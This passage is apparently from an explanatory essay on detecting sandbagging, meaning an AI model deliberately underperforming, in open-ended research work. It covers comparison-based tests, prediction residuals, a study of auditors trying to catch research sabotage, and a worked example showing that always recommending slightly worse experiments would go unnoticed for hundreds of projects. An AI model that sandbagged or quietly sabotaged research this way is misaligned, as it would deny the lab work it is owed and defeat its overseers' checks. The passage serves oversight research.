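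*Propensities Please* uses a similar comparison. It asks each question with and without the claim that it tests a dangerous ability, and looks for sandbagging only on questions the model answered correctly without the claim. A lab copying this design would also need to repeat the version without the claim, because even an honest model can fail a question it got right the first time. If an honest model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, it will fail a third of those it first got right.

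Predictions also depend on the earlier models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the availability of similar models affected how well they could predict a score, so an unusual model's scores are harder to predict and the model is more likely to look as if it is holding back. If every earlier model had held back on capability research to the same degree as B, the prediction would already include the shortfall, and B's residual would be close to zero.

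### Why research is harder to check than a test

The tests in the auditing game had clear right answers, but AISI's researchers say sandbagging may be harder to detect in open-ended work, such as deciding which direction a research project should take. It may be impossible to produce an ideal example of such work for training. If the lab's best engineer has made a program 15% faster, the lab can train B on that solution, but it has no example of the 30% speedup that B might be capable of. Reinforcement learning could help if the lab can measure the result, as it can with running time, but it can't easily measure whether a research plan was the best one available.

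People struggle to detect deliberate sabotage in research. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), 25 people with AI assistance read records of research projects and judged whether each contained sabotage. They had five guesses at what had gone wrong. Sabotage meant any deliberate action that made the main result incorrect, such as adding a bug to the code, leaving out a result or choosing a poor method. Holding back can be harder to spot, because every result B reports may be correct.

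Mistakes in research also take longer to notice than wrong answers on a test. A poor choice of training data may show up only months later, when a large model performs worse than expected, and by then many people have made other changes.

Many research decisions also have several defensible answers. Suppose B must repeatedly recommend one of three experiments, with chances of success of 30%, 25% and 20%. Over 20 projects, always choosing the best would produce six successes on average, and always choosing the worst would produce four. The lab would lose a third of its successes, but would need about 290 projects with each strategy to detect the difference reliably. A reviewer who looked at B's recommendations one at a time would find a reasonable case for each.
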